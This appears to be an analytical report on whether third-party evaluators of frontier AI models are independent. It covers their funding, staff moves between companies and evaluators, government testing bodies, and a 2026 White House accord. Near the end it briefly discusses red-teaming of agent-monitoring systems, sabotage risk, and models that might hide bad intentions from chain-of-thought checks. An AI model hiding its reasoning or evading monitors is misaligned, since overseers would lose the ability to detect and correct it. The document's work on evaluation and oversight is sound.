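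Eleven days later, on 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. It is a single page and creates no new legal requirements, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quoted it at length. Each company promised four layers of "controls and audits":

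1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that prevent it from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team to make sure that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. Outside checks by "an independent external auditor or evaluator", who makes "independent assessments" of how well the company's controls and monitoring work.
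4. An independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from the internal teams and the external auditors and sees that the company deals with what they find.

The third promise uses the word "independent" twice, but the Accord doesn't define it. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objected that the Accord doesn't say who may do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire the firm that helped design its controls, or agree on a scope so narrow that it excludes the major risks, and still claim to have kept its promise. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from stricter rules about who qualifies, but she is right that the Accord leaves these questions open.

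The government also left the choice of auditor and methods to the companies. There is no state-appointed common auditor or single testing method, and the companies will meet regularly to set standards, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The signatories said "it may make sense" to turn the steps into law later. The phrase "auditor or evaluator" is broad enough to include METR, an accounting firm or a contractor such as Booz Allen, which already evaluates AI systems for clients.

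On 3 December members of the administration's AI task force met representatives of the companies and set dates. CNA (2026) reported the White House's account of what the companies agreed:

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
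| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have the independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The companies had four weeks to find an auditor. Anthropic and OpenAI already had arrangements with METR and other assessors, so they may not have needed to look for anyone new. The Accord did not require companies to check auditors for conflicts of interest, and a company without an existing arrangement would have had little time to do so.

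The Accord shows that an administration opposed to regulation still saw some value in an outside check, but not that it preferred non-profits or had much interest in finding out whether an auditor is independent. The auditor's reports go to a committee of the company's own board, and officials who don't receive them can't give them more or less weight than the company's.

### Governments with their own testers

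In June, Trump had ordered a voluntary system for the government itself to examine advanced models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The firm's lawyers thought the Accord went in the opposite direction. It was also unclear what the June system measured. In *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Senator Warner, 2026), five Democratic senators complained of opaque standards for judging whether a model threatened national security.

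Britain had committed to state testing much earlier. From November 2023 the AI Security Institute built what it called one of the largest safety evaluation teams in the world, published results for four large language models from major companies and began joint testing with its American counterpart. Ministers could have relied on non-profits instead and given the money to METR and Apollo, but they may have wanted testers who could work with secret information or who had to answer to them. Still, the institute also funds METR and let SaferAI review its methods, so the government evidently doesn't see its own testers as a complete replacement for outsiders.

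The American testing centre is much weaker. It has changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and it receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what Britain spends on its institute. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported in November that the administration had hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute has been acting director since. CAISSI has also stopped publishing its research, and by August members of Congress were asking why it no longer released reports on how safely AI systems performed.

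Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI's connection to the White House had grown closer too. Its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the administration might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry, while others thought that being closer to the president could bring it more influence and money. The former officials spoke anonymously, the White House did not answer specific questions, and the article gave no example of an altered finding. Still, a government institute with no commercial stake can depend on politicians much as an evaluator can depend on a company. An opposition senator has little reason to trust it more than METR if she thinks the White House controls what it says.

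While CAISSI publishes nothing, legislators and foreign governments have fewer sources of public evidence about American models. They can read the companies' system cards or turn to outside evaluators. This probably helps explain METR's prominence in Washington in autumn 2026. When METR's president asked senators on 30 September for more public reporting on AI incidents, the government's own testers had already stopped publishing. If CAISSI had been working and publishing its results, the senators would have had another source, with no commercial stake and perhaps better access to classified information.

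A greater need for outside evidence doesn't guarantee that the executive branch will want it. An administration that has let its own centre stop publishing may be no more willing to read bad news from METR. It could find public warnings from outsiders less welcome than confidential ones from CAISI. The supply of outside evidence isn't secure either, because the companies can limit outside evaluators' access and stop using them, as the Associated Press noted.

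### Would the same finding persuade officials under another name?

Nobody can tell from contracts and citations alone whether governments rely on an evaluator because it is independent, because it is skilled, or because they lack alternatives. An experiment could separate these reasons if researchers gave officials the same account of a model's dangers but varied the named source, a method Hovland and Weiss used with students. Comparing OpenAI with METR wouldn't be enough, because they differ in knowledge as well as motive, as did Oppenheimer and Pravda, two of the sources in Hovland and Weiss's study.

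The researchers would have to describe the same investigators to every official, with the same experience and access to the model. They could tell some officials that the developer had chosen and paid the investigators, and others that a foundation had. If the second group believed the investigators' account more, the difference would be due to independence. To measure the effect of scarcity, they could also tell half of each group that a government institute had tested the model, and see whether those officials gave the investigators' account less weight.

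They would also need to vary the message. Officials who already want strict rules may accept a warning from almost anyone, and those who favour self-policing may accept any reassurance. An evaluator's independence would matter most if it could persuade officials who want strict rules that a model was safe, or those who favour self-policing that it was dangerous.

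## Who pays the evaluators, and does it matter?

Casar and Blumenthal didn't ask who funds METR, but funding is still a sensible place for an official to start checking an evaluator's independence, because grants and contracts, unlike most private loyalties, leave records.

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a 2026 paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, traced every evaluation that developers cited in 75 public system cards to the organisation behind it and that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations it mapped, 68% were the developers' own, leaving about 166 from outside, or roughly two per system card. The same few outside evaluators recur across developers, and some take money from the developers they help evaluate. A small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources pays for most of this work, and the funding is more concentrated than chance would produce.

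The paper covers only the funding that evaluators and funders disclose. It also tallies evaluations, so a quick automated quiz may count as much as a month of expert red teaming, and it leaves out outside tests that no developer cited. The funding is concentrated, which is unsurprising because few foundations take an interest in AI risk. None of this shows that a funder changed a result, but if several evaluators depend on the same donors, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because they may overlook the same problems.

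### Donations or fees?

METR is funded mainly by donations and, according to its *Featured Research* page, takes no compensation for its risk assessments. It also refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. Its earlier rule was less strict. In a fundraising post on the Effective Altruism Forum, METR was open to gifts from company employees who weren't senior decision-makers, as long as such gifts made up less than half of its funding.

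METR's first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding collaborative based at TED, the conference organisation. The collaborative raised about $38 million for Canary, a joint project with RAND to develop tests for dangerous capabilities, and about $17 million of that was for METR, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). By August 2026 METR had announced raising $71 million in six months, according to Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR, la organización que Anthropic propone* (2026). The news site Protos doubled this to $142 million a year, which is a poor guide to METR's income because donors often spread a commitment over several years, and one good half-year may not be followed by another.

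METR says it needs so much money because it has to compete with AI companies' salaries. Part of its job is to judge companies' arguments that their models are safe. Those arguments increasingly depend on details of how the models were trained, and the people who can follow them could also work for the companies. METR also says independent funding lets it choose the most promising research. But its capacity depends on how much donors give, which won't necessarily rise when companies produce more models that need testing.

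Apollo Research charges the developer. It generally asks for "fair market value", according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), and argues that evaluation should follow the model of larger, well-established industries, in which evaluators are fairly paid. It won't take work if the payment depends on the outcome, and it refuses other grants or investments from organisations that it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Apollo also bars staff from evaluating any company in which they have a financial interest. The rule as stated would still let someone with shares in OpenAI test a model from Anthropic, although OpenAI might gain if its competitor did badly.

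There is a good case for evaluators charging the companies they test. The company that creates the risk pays to test for it, and the supply of tests can grow with the industry. A contract also makes explicit what the company is paying for. Illinois has adopted a version of this model. From January 2028, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to commission independent audits of their compliance, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

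But a fee that doesn't depend on this year's result can still influence it, because the company will decide next year whether to hire the evaluator again. Thurnherr and colleagues warned about this repeat-business problem, and Apollo's rule against outcome-based fees doesn't remove it. The pressure may be greater on a business whose investors expect it to grow. Irregular, a commercial security-testing firm, advertises itself with a September 2025 headline, *Anthropic And OpenAI Pay This $450 Million Startup To Test AI’s Capacity For Evil*. Donors can also refuse to renew a grant, but they don't usually have a product waiting for the evaluator's approval.

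### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Economists have tested what happens when companies stop choosing and paying their own auditors. The Indian state of Gujarat required heavily polluting factories to hire an outside auditor each year to measure their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year randomised trial with 473 of these factories.

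About half of the factories kept the old system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. They also had technicians repeat a random sample of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, they paid auditors more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories they audited cut pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Some audit firms worked under both systems and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the arrangement evidently mattered more than who the auditors were.

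The factories got lenient readings without a written bargain because an auditor who found too many violations could expect to lose the client. Apollo's rules leave the same incentive in place, but the effect is probably smaller. Apollo publishes research under its own name in a small field where a bad mistake could ruin it, so it has more to lose from a false result than a pollution auditor in Surat did. Its staff also joined an organisation whose stated purpose is to reduce catastrophic risk.

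The trial is only partly encouraging for METR. The reform stopped factories from paying their auditors, but it also stopped factories from choosing them and added checks on the auditors' work. METR has made only the first change, by refusing fees. Anthropic still chose METR, and nobody routinely repeats METR's measurements. Because the researchers made these changes together, their trial can't show how much refusing fees achieves by itself.

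Developers can also pay for evaluations through a shared fund. Leading developers and philanthropists set up the AI Safety Fund in late 2023 with more than $10 million. The fund chose a group of projects from over 100 proposals, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. One grant paid SecureBio to test whether AI agents could carry out tasks that would enable large-scale harm. SecureBio now evaluates Anthropic, so it has received money that came partly from the industry it assesses. This tie is weaker than a direct fee, since the money did not necessarily come from Anthropic.

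### Epoch AI and FrontierMath

Epoch AI takes both donations and fees. According to its *Funders* page, it relies mainly on donors but has evaluated models for xAI and Google DeepMind and run a small pilot for Anthropic. It tries to charge at least as much as industry consultants so that donors don't subsidise its clients. Its best-known work for a company is FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems launched in November 2024.

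On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored about 25% on FrontierMath, where earlier models had solved less than 2% of the problems. The same day, Epoch updated its paper on the benchmark to acknowledge OpenAI's support. Some of the mathematicians who had written the problems didn't know about OpenAI's support. In January 2025, after complaints spread online, Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu admitted that Epoch should have been more open, and explained that its contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3.

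Besides funding the benchmark, OpenAI owned the problems and had access to most of them and their solutions, under a verbal agreement not to use them in training. Other developers didn't have this access. A mathematician deciding whether to contribute, or a reader comparing o3 with another company's model, would have wanted to know this.

The confidentiality clause compromised Epoch's independence in fact, because OpenAI controlled what Epoch could publish about its own benchmark. That doesn't mean the scores were wrong, and no evidence emerged that OpenAI had trained on the problems or that Epoch had designed them to flatter o3. Epoch was also willing to publish a result that embarrassed its client. In April 2025 it reported that the released version of o3 had scored about 10% in its own test. The lower score didn't prove that OpenAI had misreported anything, because the released model differed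 from the one OpenAI had tested in December.

Epoch AI now promises to disclose any research sponsorship or data-access agreement with industry. When considering a partner, it asks whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it can publish. It has also found other funding for FrontierMath, including $70,000 from Coefficient Giving in March 2025 and a grant from Schmidt Sciences that December. But OpenAI remains a partner, and Epoch lists it for an audit of FrontierMath's data in 2026. Epoch has mainly changed what it discloses about its clients, and still accepts much the same ones.

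Epoch also invests some of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks, as part of a diversified portfolio. METR and Apollo don't mention having such investments. Epoch reasons that if AI advances quickly, its work will matter more and the shares will help pay for it. This is a reasonable hedge, but it gives Epoch a financial interest in AI companies doing well.

| | METR | Apollo Research | Epoch AI |
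|---|---|---|---|
| Fees from AI developers | None | Generally market value | At least what industry consultants charge |
| Other support | Donations, free tokens, some government money | No grants or investments from organisations it evaluates, outside its contracts | Donations, government contracts, returns on investments |
| Main safeguards | Refuses gifts from company employees and discloses conflicts that it can't remove | Refuses fees that depend on results and recuses staff with a financial interest | Seeks editorial independence and discloses industry sponsorship |
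| Main remaining weakness | Depends on donors and free tokens | Clients decide whether to hire it again | Has clients, and owns shares, in the industry it measures |

### Free use of the models

Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and others have given METR free tokens as well as access to their models. Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and companies charge customers for them by the million. METR uses the free ones for evaluations, research and engineering.

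These uses create different kinds of dependence. An evaluator can't test a model without running it, and it seems reasonable for the developer to bear that cost, much as a company gives its accountants a room to work in. Tokens for general research and engineering are closer to a donation, because METR would otherwise have to buy them or do less work. In its fundraising post, METR acknowledged both as examples of the "conflicting incentives" it wasn't immune to.

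How much this matters depends on what the tokens are worth. METR could easily replace tokens worth 1% of its budget, but a company could do it real damage by withdrawing tokens worth 30%. METR's funding page calls the amount "significant" but doesn't give a value. On its *Financial Transparency* page, MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, values the access that OpenAI gave it to ChatGPT Pro and Codex, a coding tool, at $120,000 in March 2026. METR could publish a similar estimate using the companies' list prices.

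Donors could also pay for the computing. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving gave Epoch $600,000 for its compute budget. With a similar grant, METR could buy access to released models like any other customer and accept free tokens only for unreleased ones.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. An evaluator whose engineers use free access to Claude for their daily work might struggle to meet the operational requirement. Outsiders can't tell whether METR would meet it without knowing how much of its work relies on each company's models.

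### Donors with a stake in Anthropic

In September 2026 Kevin Bass, who writes on Substack, claimed in a post on X that Dustin Moskovitz's shares in Anthropic help to fund METR, and called for a congressional investigation. Bass traced the money from the shares to Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, then to Coefficient Giving, and then to METR. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* reported that the post had almost 5 million views, but didn't check whether its claims were true.

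Moskovitz said the Anthropic shares were "entirely in our foundation" and brought him no personal benefit. Forbes valued the holding at $500 million in November 2025 and later estimated that it was at most 0.8% of Anthropic. At Anthropic's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, 0.8% would be worth about $7.7 billion. Outsiders can't check these estimates against Good Ventures' latest tax filing, which reports $10.1 billion in assets, because it groups private holdings together and doesn't name Anthropic.

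Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, replied that the shares hadn't literally gone to Coefficient Giving. That may be true, but a rise in the value of Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation still gives them more to donate through Coefficient Giving.

The weakest part of Bass's argument is the connection between Coefficient Giving and METR. METR's public list of supporters doesn't include Coefficient Giving. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an unsigned newsletter article, reports that METR's predecessor received about $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022, when METR was still a team inside the Alignment Research Center. That is about 2% of what METR raised in six months of 2026. Although the article is otherwise critical of the field's funding, it credits METR with deliberately moving away from Open Philanthropy's funding.

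But METR's list isn't complete. It ends with "many others" and includes pooled funds run by Longview Philanthropy and Effektiv Spenden, which combine gifts from many people, so readers can't trace each dollar to its donor. Some of Moskovitz's money could therefore reach METR indirectly, but the public record doesn't show that it does, let alone that METR relies on him.

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has a better-documented connection. According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, he led Anthropic's first large funding round, of $124 million in 2021, and is an observer on its board. He also backs the Survival and Flourishing Fund. METR lists the fund's recommendations among its sources of support but doesn't give the sum.

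Tallinn is also the main funder of SaferAI, the Paris group that reviewed UK AISI's methods. SaferAI rates AI companies' safety practices, and Anthropic consistently comes first. An Anthropic researcher advises SaferAI on projects that include the ratings. This looks bad, but the same article reports that SaferAI has lowered Anthropic's rating three times, from 2.2 out of 5 to the equivalent of 1.7. It probably wouldn't have done so if it wanted to please an Anthropic investor. The downgrades don't rule out subtler favouritism, since SaferAI could still be gentler with Anthropic than with OpenAI.

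If a damaging report reduced Anthropic's value by 1%, a donor with a 0.8% stake would lose about $77 million, more than METR raised from all its donors in those six months. But to protect that stake, the donor would have to get METR to change its findings, and METR would have to value the donor's money more than its reputation. With many donors, METR could refuse and still fund its work.

METR's rules still treat employees and investors oddly. An Anthropic engineer can't give METR $100, but the ban on employee gifts doesn't stop a shareholder from giving $10 million. This difference may soon matter more, because Anthropic's seven co-founders pledged in January 2026 to give away 80% of their wealth, and much of it could go to charities that support AI safety work. METR would have to refuse a gift directed by a serving co-founder. It is less clear whether METR should accept a grant from a foundation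 that a co-founder had endowed but no longer controlled.

### Can a charity remove a conflict of interest?

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that critics and defenders focus too much on individual donors. He mapped the funders and staff of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations that includes METR. Billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities create or support evaluators, and staff move between all three. Even if everyone involved has honest intentions, he doubts that the public should trust evaluators that come out of this system.

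Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell, the charity was called "Carboniferous Giving" and the evaluators were called "Cleaner Futures". He also quotes METR's test for conflicts of interest among staff who work on a risk assessment, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would have "materially less trust in the assessment". He thinks the same test should apply to funding.

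This is a fair test of independence in appearance, but some of his comparisons involve much closer ties than METR has. He links to the World Health Organization's statement on the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World, which the tobacco company Philip Morris funded directly, and to research on drug trials that drug companies sponsor. METR doesn't take Anthropic's money, and Moskovitz and Tallinn don't run Anthropic.

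Research on drug trials helps show how money can influence a study. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) combined 75 papers comparing drug and medical device studies by sponsor. Industry-sponsored studies reported favourable results 27% more often than other studies and reached favourable conclusions 34% more often. If 50 out of 100 other studies had favourable results, about 64 out of 100 industry-sponsored ones would. The conclusions of industry-sponsored studies also agreed less often with their results.

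The review didn't find industry studies worse on the usual checks for bias, such as whether researchers had assigned patients to treatments properly. They did better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who receives which treatment. A sponsor can pass these checks and still get the result it wants, for example by comparing its drug with a weak competitor or choosing a favourable dose. AI evaluators make similar choices when they decide which dangers to test for and how hard to push a model, so a reader who checks only whether they followed their stated method could miss bias in those choices.

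The review compared existing studies and didn't assign sponsors at random, so some of the difference may arise because companies pay for trials of drugs they already expect to work. The review also doesn't measure the effect of a donor with an indirect stake. A drug company owns the product and often helps to design the trial and write it up, while a foundation that owns less than 1% of Anthropic has a weaker motive and usually no part in designing METR's tests.

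Such a donor can still influence the field by choosing to fund groups whose questions already interest it, even if it never asks an evaluator to soften a finding. The drug trials therefore give more reason to worry about which dangers evaluators study than about whether a particular METR report is accurate.

Bass claims that Anthropic gains both from alarming stories about AI, which make its technology look powerful, and from METR's "curiously positive" reviews. If alarming and reassuring reports both count as evidence of corruption, no METR report could count against his theory. A fairer test would be whether METR is consistently more lenient towards Anthropic than UK AISI is when both test the same model, and whether METR is equally lenient towards OpenAI.

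SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that it is not, because METR isn't meaningfully independent, has too few staff, and has no authority over Anthropic that the company can't take away. METR's recent fundraising could fix the staff shortage, but more donations, even from donors with no connection to AI, would not give it that authority.

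### When most of the money comes from one funder

Epoch's funding is much more closely tied to Moskovitz than METR's, though critics have concentrated on METR. Epoch's list of donations shows about $47.8 million from Coefficient Giving since June 2022, including $22.7 million in October 2026. The other donations with stated amounts total about $2.2 million, so Coefficient Giving provided about 96% of the combined sum. The list leaves out donations below $70,000, income from contracts and the size of one grant from Schmidt Sciences, but none of these is likely to change that share much.

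An organisation that relies heavily on one funder has to consider what happens if that funder leaves. Open Philanthropy had given Redwood Research about $25 million over the years. Redwood's reported revenue fell from about $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. It spent $2.9 million in 2024 and kept going on its reserves. The fall may overstate the loss of funding, because American charities often record an entire multi-year grant in the year the donor promises it. Redwood survived and went on to investigate the Hugging Face attack, but a group with smaller reserves might have had to close, however good its work was.

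A dominant funder also affects which organisations exist. The founder of Coordinal Research, a small AI safety group, wrote in May 2026 that the field had "effectively one big funder". He had reason to be unhappy, because Coefficient Giving had turned down his request for $1 million, and that refusal may have been correct. But if a funder declines a proposal and the applicant has no other funder to approach, that funder's view of which dangers matter becomes the field's view. Coefficient Giving has itself argued that AI safety needs more funders.

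Nobody seems to have a reliable figure for Coefficient Giving's share of the field's funding. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* puts it at 30 to 40% of all tracked funding for AI safety research, based on $336 million in grants since 2017, but later gives $336 million as the total Coefficient Giving has distributed to all causes since 2011. These two descriptions of the $336 million can't both be right. The ICML paper's finding that funding is concentrated is more trustworthy, though it covers only the evaluations in system cards.

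The newsletter also claims that nothing prevents Anthropic's connections from influencing Coefficient Giving's grants. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient Giving, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. The newsletter found no evidence that these ties had affected a grant. It overstates its case, because Coefficient Giving has rules on conflicts of interest. Staff who investigate a grant must disclose any conflict to their manager and the others who approve it. Depending on how serious the conflict is, Coefficient Giving can bring in an independent reviewer or remove the investigator from the decision.

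These rules could deal with a grant officer whose spouse works at Anthropic, but they are less useful if the conflict comes from the foundation's own assets. Every grant officer works for an organisation whose main funders own shares in Anthropic, so replacing one officer with another doesn't help. The foundation could sell the shares, or publish the size of the holding and let other donors fund Anthropic's evaluators.

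### Government money

METR and Epoch both take some government funding, which avoids a commercial stake. Epoch has advised the European AI Office and Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. RAND depends on government money much more than either does.

Working for a government can limit what an evaluator publishes. Epoch AI prefers work that it can publish, but cites advice to governments on sensitive topics as an example of an exception. Some of this secrecy is sensible, because a public description of how to get weapons advice from a model could help someone get it. But an evaluator that can't publish a finding because of a government contract is no freer to inform the public than one bound by a company's confidentiality agreement.

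Officials may also pay for reviews of their own work. When SaferAI reviewed UK AISI's methods, its relationship with its client was much like Apollo's with OpenAI. The client chose the reviewer, paid the fee and could decide whether to hire it again. Officials probably have less reason than a company to want a flattering review, since they don't sell models, but a minister who has promised voters that the country leads the world in AI safety would not want a critical one.

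Public funding may include money from the same private donors. The US National Science Foundation runs a $10.9 million AI safety research programme in partnership with Open Philanthropy, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. A researcher with a grant from the programme could truthfully name a federal agency as her funder and still depend partly on money from Moskovitz and Tuna.

Which government pays also matters. British officials may find METR more credible because their own institute supports it. An American official who dislikes European regulation may notice that METR receives money from the British government and the EU and wonder whether it shares their views. METR could reduce that suspicion by publishing the amounts, which would show that they are a small part of its income.

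## Do staff moves and personal ties compromise evaluators?

A non-profit can refuse a company's money more easily than it can avoid hiring its former staff, because evaluators and developers hire from the same small pool of specialists. Some of these specialists also work in government for a time.

### Moves between companies, non-profits and government

Beth Barnes left OpenAI in 2022 and started what became METR. She started it at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that Paul Christiano founded and ran. Christiano had led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, from 2017 to 2021. In March 2024, VentureBeat reported, citing anonymous sources, that some staff at the US AI Safety Institute's parent agency were threatening to resign over his expected appointment to the institute. They were worried more about his links to effective altruism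 than about his years at OpenAI. He joined the institute later that year as its head of AI safety.

On 9 September 2026 Christiano moved again. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining the boards of both OpenAI and its non-profit foundation, though he is only a non-voting observer on the company's board. But the foundation controls the company, and he also sits on the foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety practices across OpenAI.

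Christiano is also still a senior adviser at the government's testing centre. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he will recuse himself there from all model evaluations and from everything to do with OpenAI. This stops him from influencing a test of a rival such as Anthropic, where a bad result might help OpenAI. It also means the centre loses the help of someone who had worked on evaluating advanced models, at a time when it had few staff to spare.

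Joe Benton left Anthropic for METR in 2026, and others have moved from non-profits into business. In April 2025 Tamay Besiroglu left Epoch AI with two colleagues to found Mechanize, which builds simulated workplaces for training AI systems and aims to automate all work. Three months earlier, he had apologised for Epoch's secrecy over FrontierMath. Epoch's donors had paid for research meant to help the public understand AI, and some of the researchers were now helping to speed up its development.

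Bak-Coleman gives further examples. Page Hedley advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, worked at a Georgetown research centre and ran the AI programme at the grant-maker Longview Philanthropy before co-founding Guidelight, a member of the AI Evaluator Forum. Rajiv Dattani, a board member and former chief operating officer of METR, was a founding adviser to Transluce. Bak-Coleman considers such careers typical, but his map of connections doesn't show what proportion of evaluators' staff have worked for a developer. In a field this small, a map of almost any group of experienced people would show many connections.

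### The hope of a future job

An evaluator who would like to work at OpenAI has a reason not to annoy the people who might hire her. METR weakens this motive by paying base salaries that its *Careers* page describes as competitive with those at top AI companies. But much of the reward for working at a fast-growing company comes from its shares, which METR, as a charity, can't offer.

Economists have studied this motive at credit-rating agencies, which grade how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. In *Revolving Doors on Wall Street*, Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016) compared analysts' ratings of companies they later worked for with another agency's ratings of the same companies. The analysts became more generous to their future employers before they changed jobs. They didn't inflate their ratings of other companies, so general optimism can't explain the result.

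An evaluator can be compromised without having a particular job in mind. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, found that US patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. The examiners were also lenient towards other firms that might have hired them.

But an ambitious employee can also impress a future employer by being tough. DeHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015) tested this in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* by following the careers of 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator, who had worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. Their measures of toughness included how much of investors' losses the SEC recovered and whether it named the chief executive as a defendant. Overall, lawyers who later left for private law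 firms had been tougher, which suggests they were showing off their skill. The study also found some signs of leniency among lawyers based in Washington.

Kempf (2020), in *The Job Rating Game*, reached a similar conclusion about some rating analysts. Investment banks were more likely to hire the accurate ones, so an analyst who wanted a job at a bank had a reason to be accurate.

These results are compatible if the effect depends on whether an employer can see good work. A lawyer's victories are public, and a high credit rating looks wrong when the borrower defaults. Some of METR's work is similarly easy to judge. In 2026 one of its staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR. A METR employee and a Redwood employee later did the same at OpenAI. A tester who wants a job at either company has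 good reason to find as many vulnerabilities as she can.

If a reviewer lets a weak step pass in a company's written argument that its model is safe, probably nobody will ever know, because most models don't cause a catastrophe whether or not the argument was sound. An evaluator's hope of a job at the company is therefore more worrying in METR's reviews of risk reports than in its attacks on monitoring systems.

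Companies also hire people for their contacts. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) found that lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator lost an average of 24% of their revenue when that senator left office. The lobbyists still knew as much about how the Senate worked, so clients had evidently been paying partly for access to the senator. A developer that hires a former government tester may likewise value her contacts in the agency as much as her technical skill.

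### Loyalty, shares and habits of thought

A former employee may also go easy on her old company out of loyalty. She knows the people who wrote the safety case, likes some of them and may trust a claim from them that she would question from a stranger. In *Former Audit Partners and Abnormal Accruals* (2004), Menon and Williams found that companies employing a former partner of their audit firm as an officer or director reported larger unexplained accounting adjustments. The auditors may have trusted their old colleague too much, or the colleague may have known how to get past them, and either would have made the audit less reliable.

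Personal loyalty is hard to distinguish from an organisation's wish to stay on good terms with the companies it studies. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, an assessment of risks inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR acknowledged that it had sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. METR said it did this because it needed strong working relationships, and an evaluator whose staff had no ties to the industry would have the same need.

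Shares are easier to deal with than feelings such as friendship, because their owner can sell them or give them away. Suppose a researcher leaves Anthropic for an evaluator and keeps shares worth $5 million. If her critical review lowered the company's value by 1%, she would lose $50,000. Apollo Research would keep her off that review. She could also give up the shares, although shares in a private company can be hard to sell.

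Shared habits of thought are the hardest problem to see. People who have spent years at AI companies may agree on which dangers are serious, what counts as good evidence and how much secrecy is reasonable. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), for example, METR accepted Anthropic's removal of some details about model training from the public version of its report as a reasonable balance between commercial secrecy and transparency. METR had seen the missing passages and may well have been right, but a consumer lawyer or a journalist might have given more weight to the public's interest. Removing one person with a conflict of interest from the team wouldn't help, because the replacement would probably think the same way.

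### What inside experience is worth

AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from the leading companies are well suited to evaluating models. They have an interest in saying so, but METR's 2025 review supports them.

Anthropic had argued that its Claude Opus 4 model posed very little risk of sabotage, partly because the model couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. Researchers check this by reading the model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. The check is less reliable if the developer's training has discouraged the model from writing down bad intentions, because the model may still have them.

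METR gave Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm, including several about this kind of training. Anthropic at first replied that the pressure on the chain of thought had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

Someone who had never trained a language model would have struggled to see that this question mattered, or that the first answer needed a follow-up. METR didn't say who asked it, and people can learn such things at universities too. Still, if METR refused to hire anyone from the industry, it would probably miss more.

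METR also asked to interview employees who hadn't seen Anthropic's answers, so it could check those answers without relying on the managers who gave them. Anthropic let METR contact staff privately. METR had completed only one interview by the time it published, and found no substantial inconsistencies. Former employees could also help with these checks, since they know which teams to ask.

An early version of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, while the published version lists 9 minor and 3 significant ones. METR says Anthropic fixed many of the problems. A good review should lead to such fixes, but the public can't compare the two versions, so a sceptic could suspect that the reviewers had become too lenient. METR could address this by publishing the issues it dropped, with the reason for each, where this wouldn't reveal confidential information.

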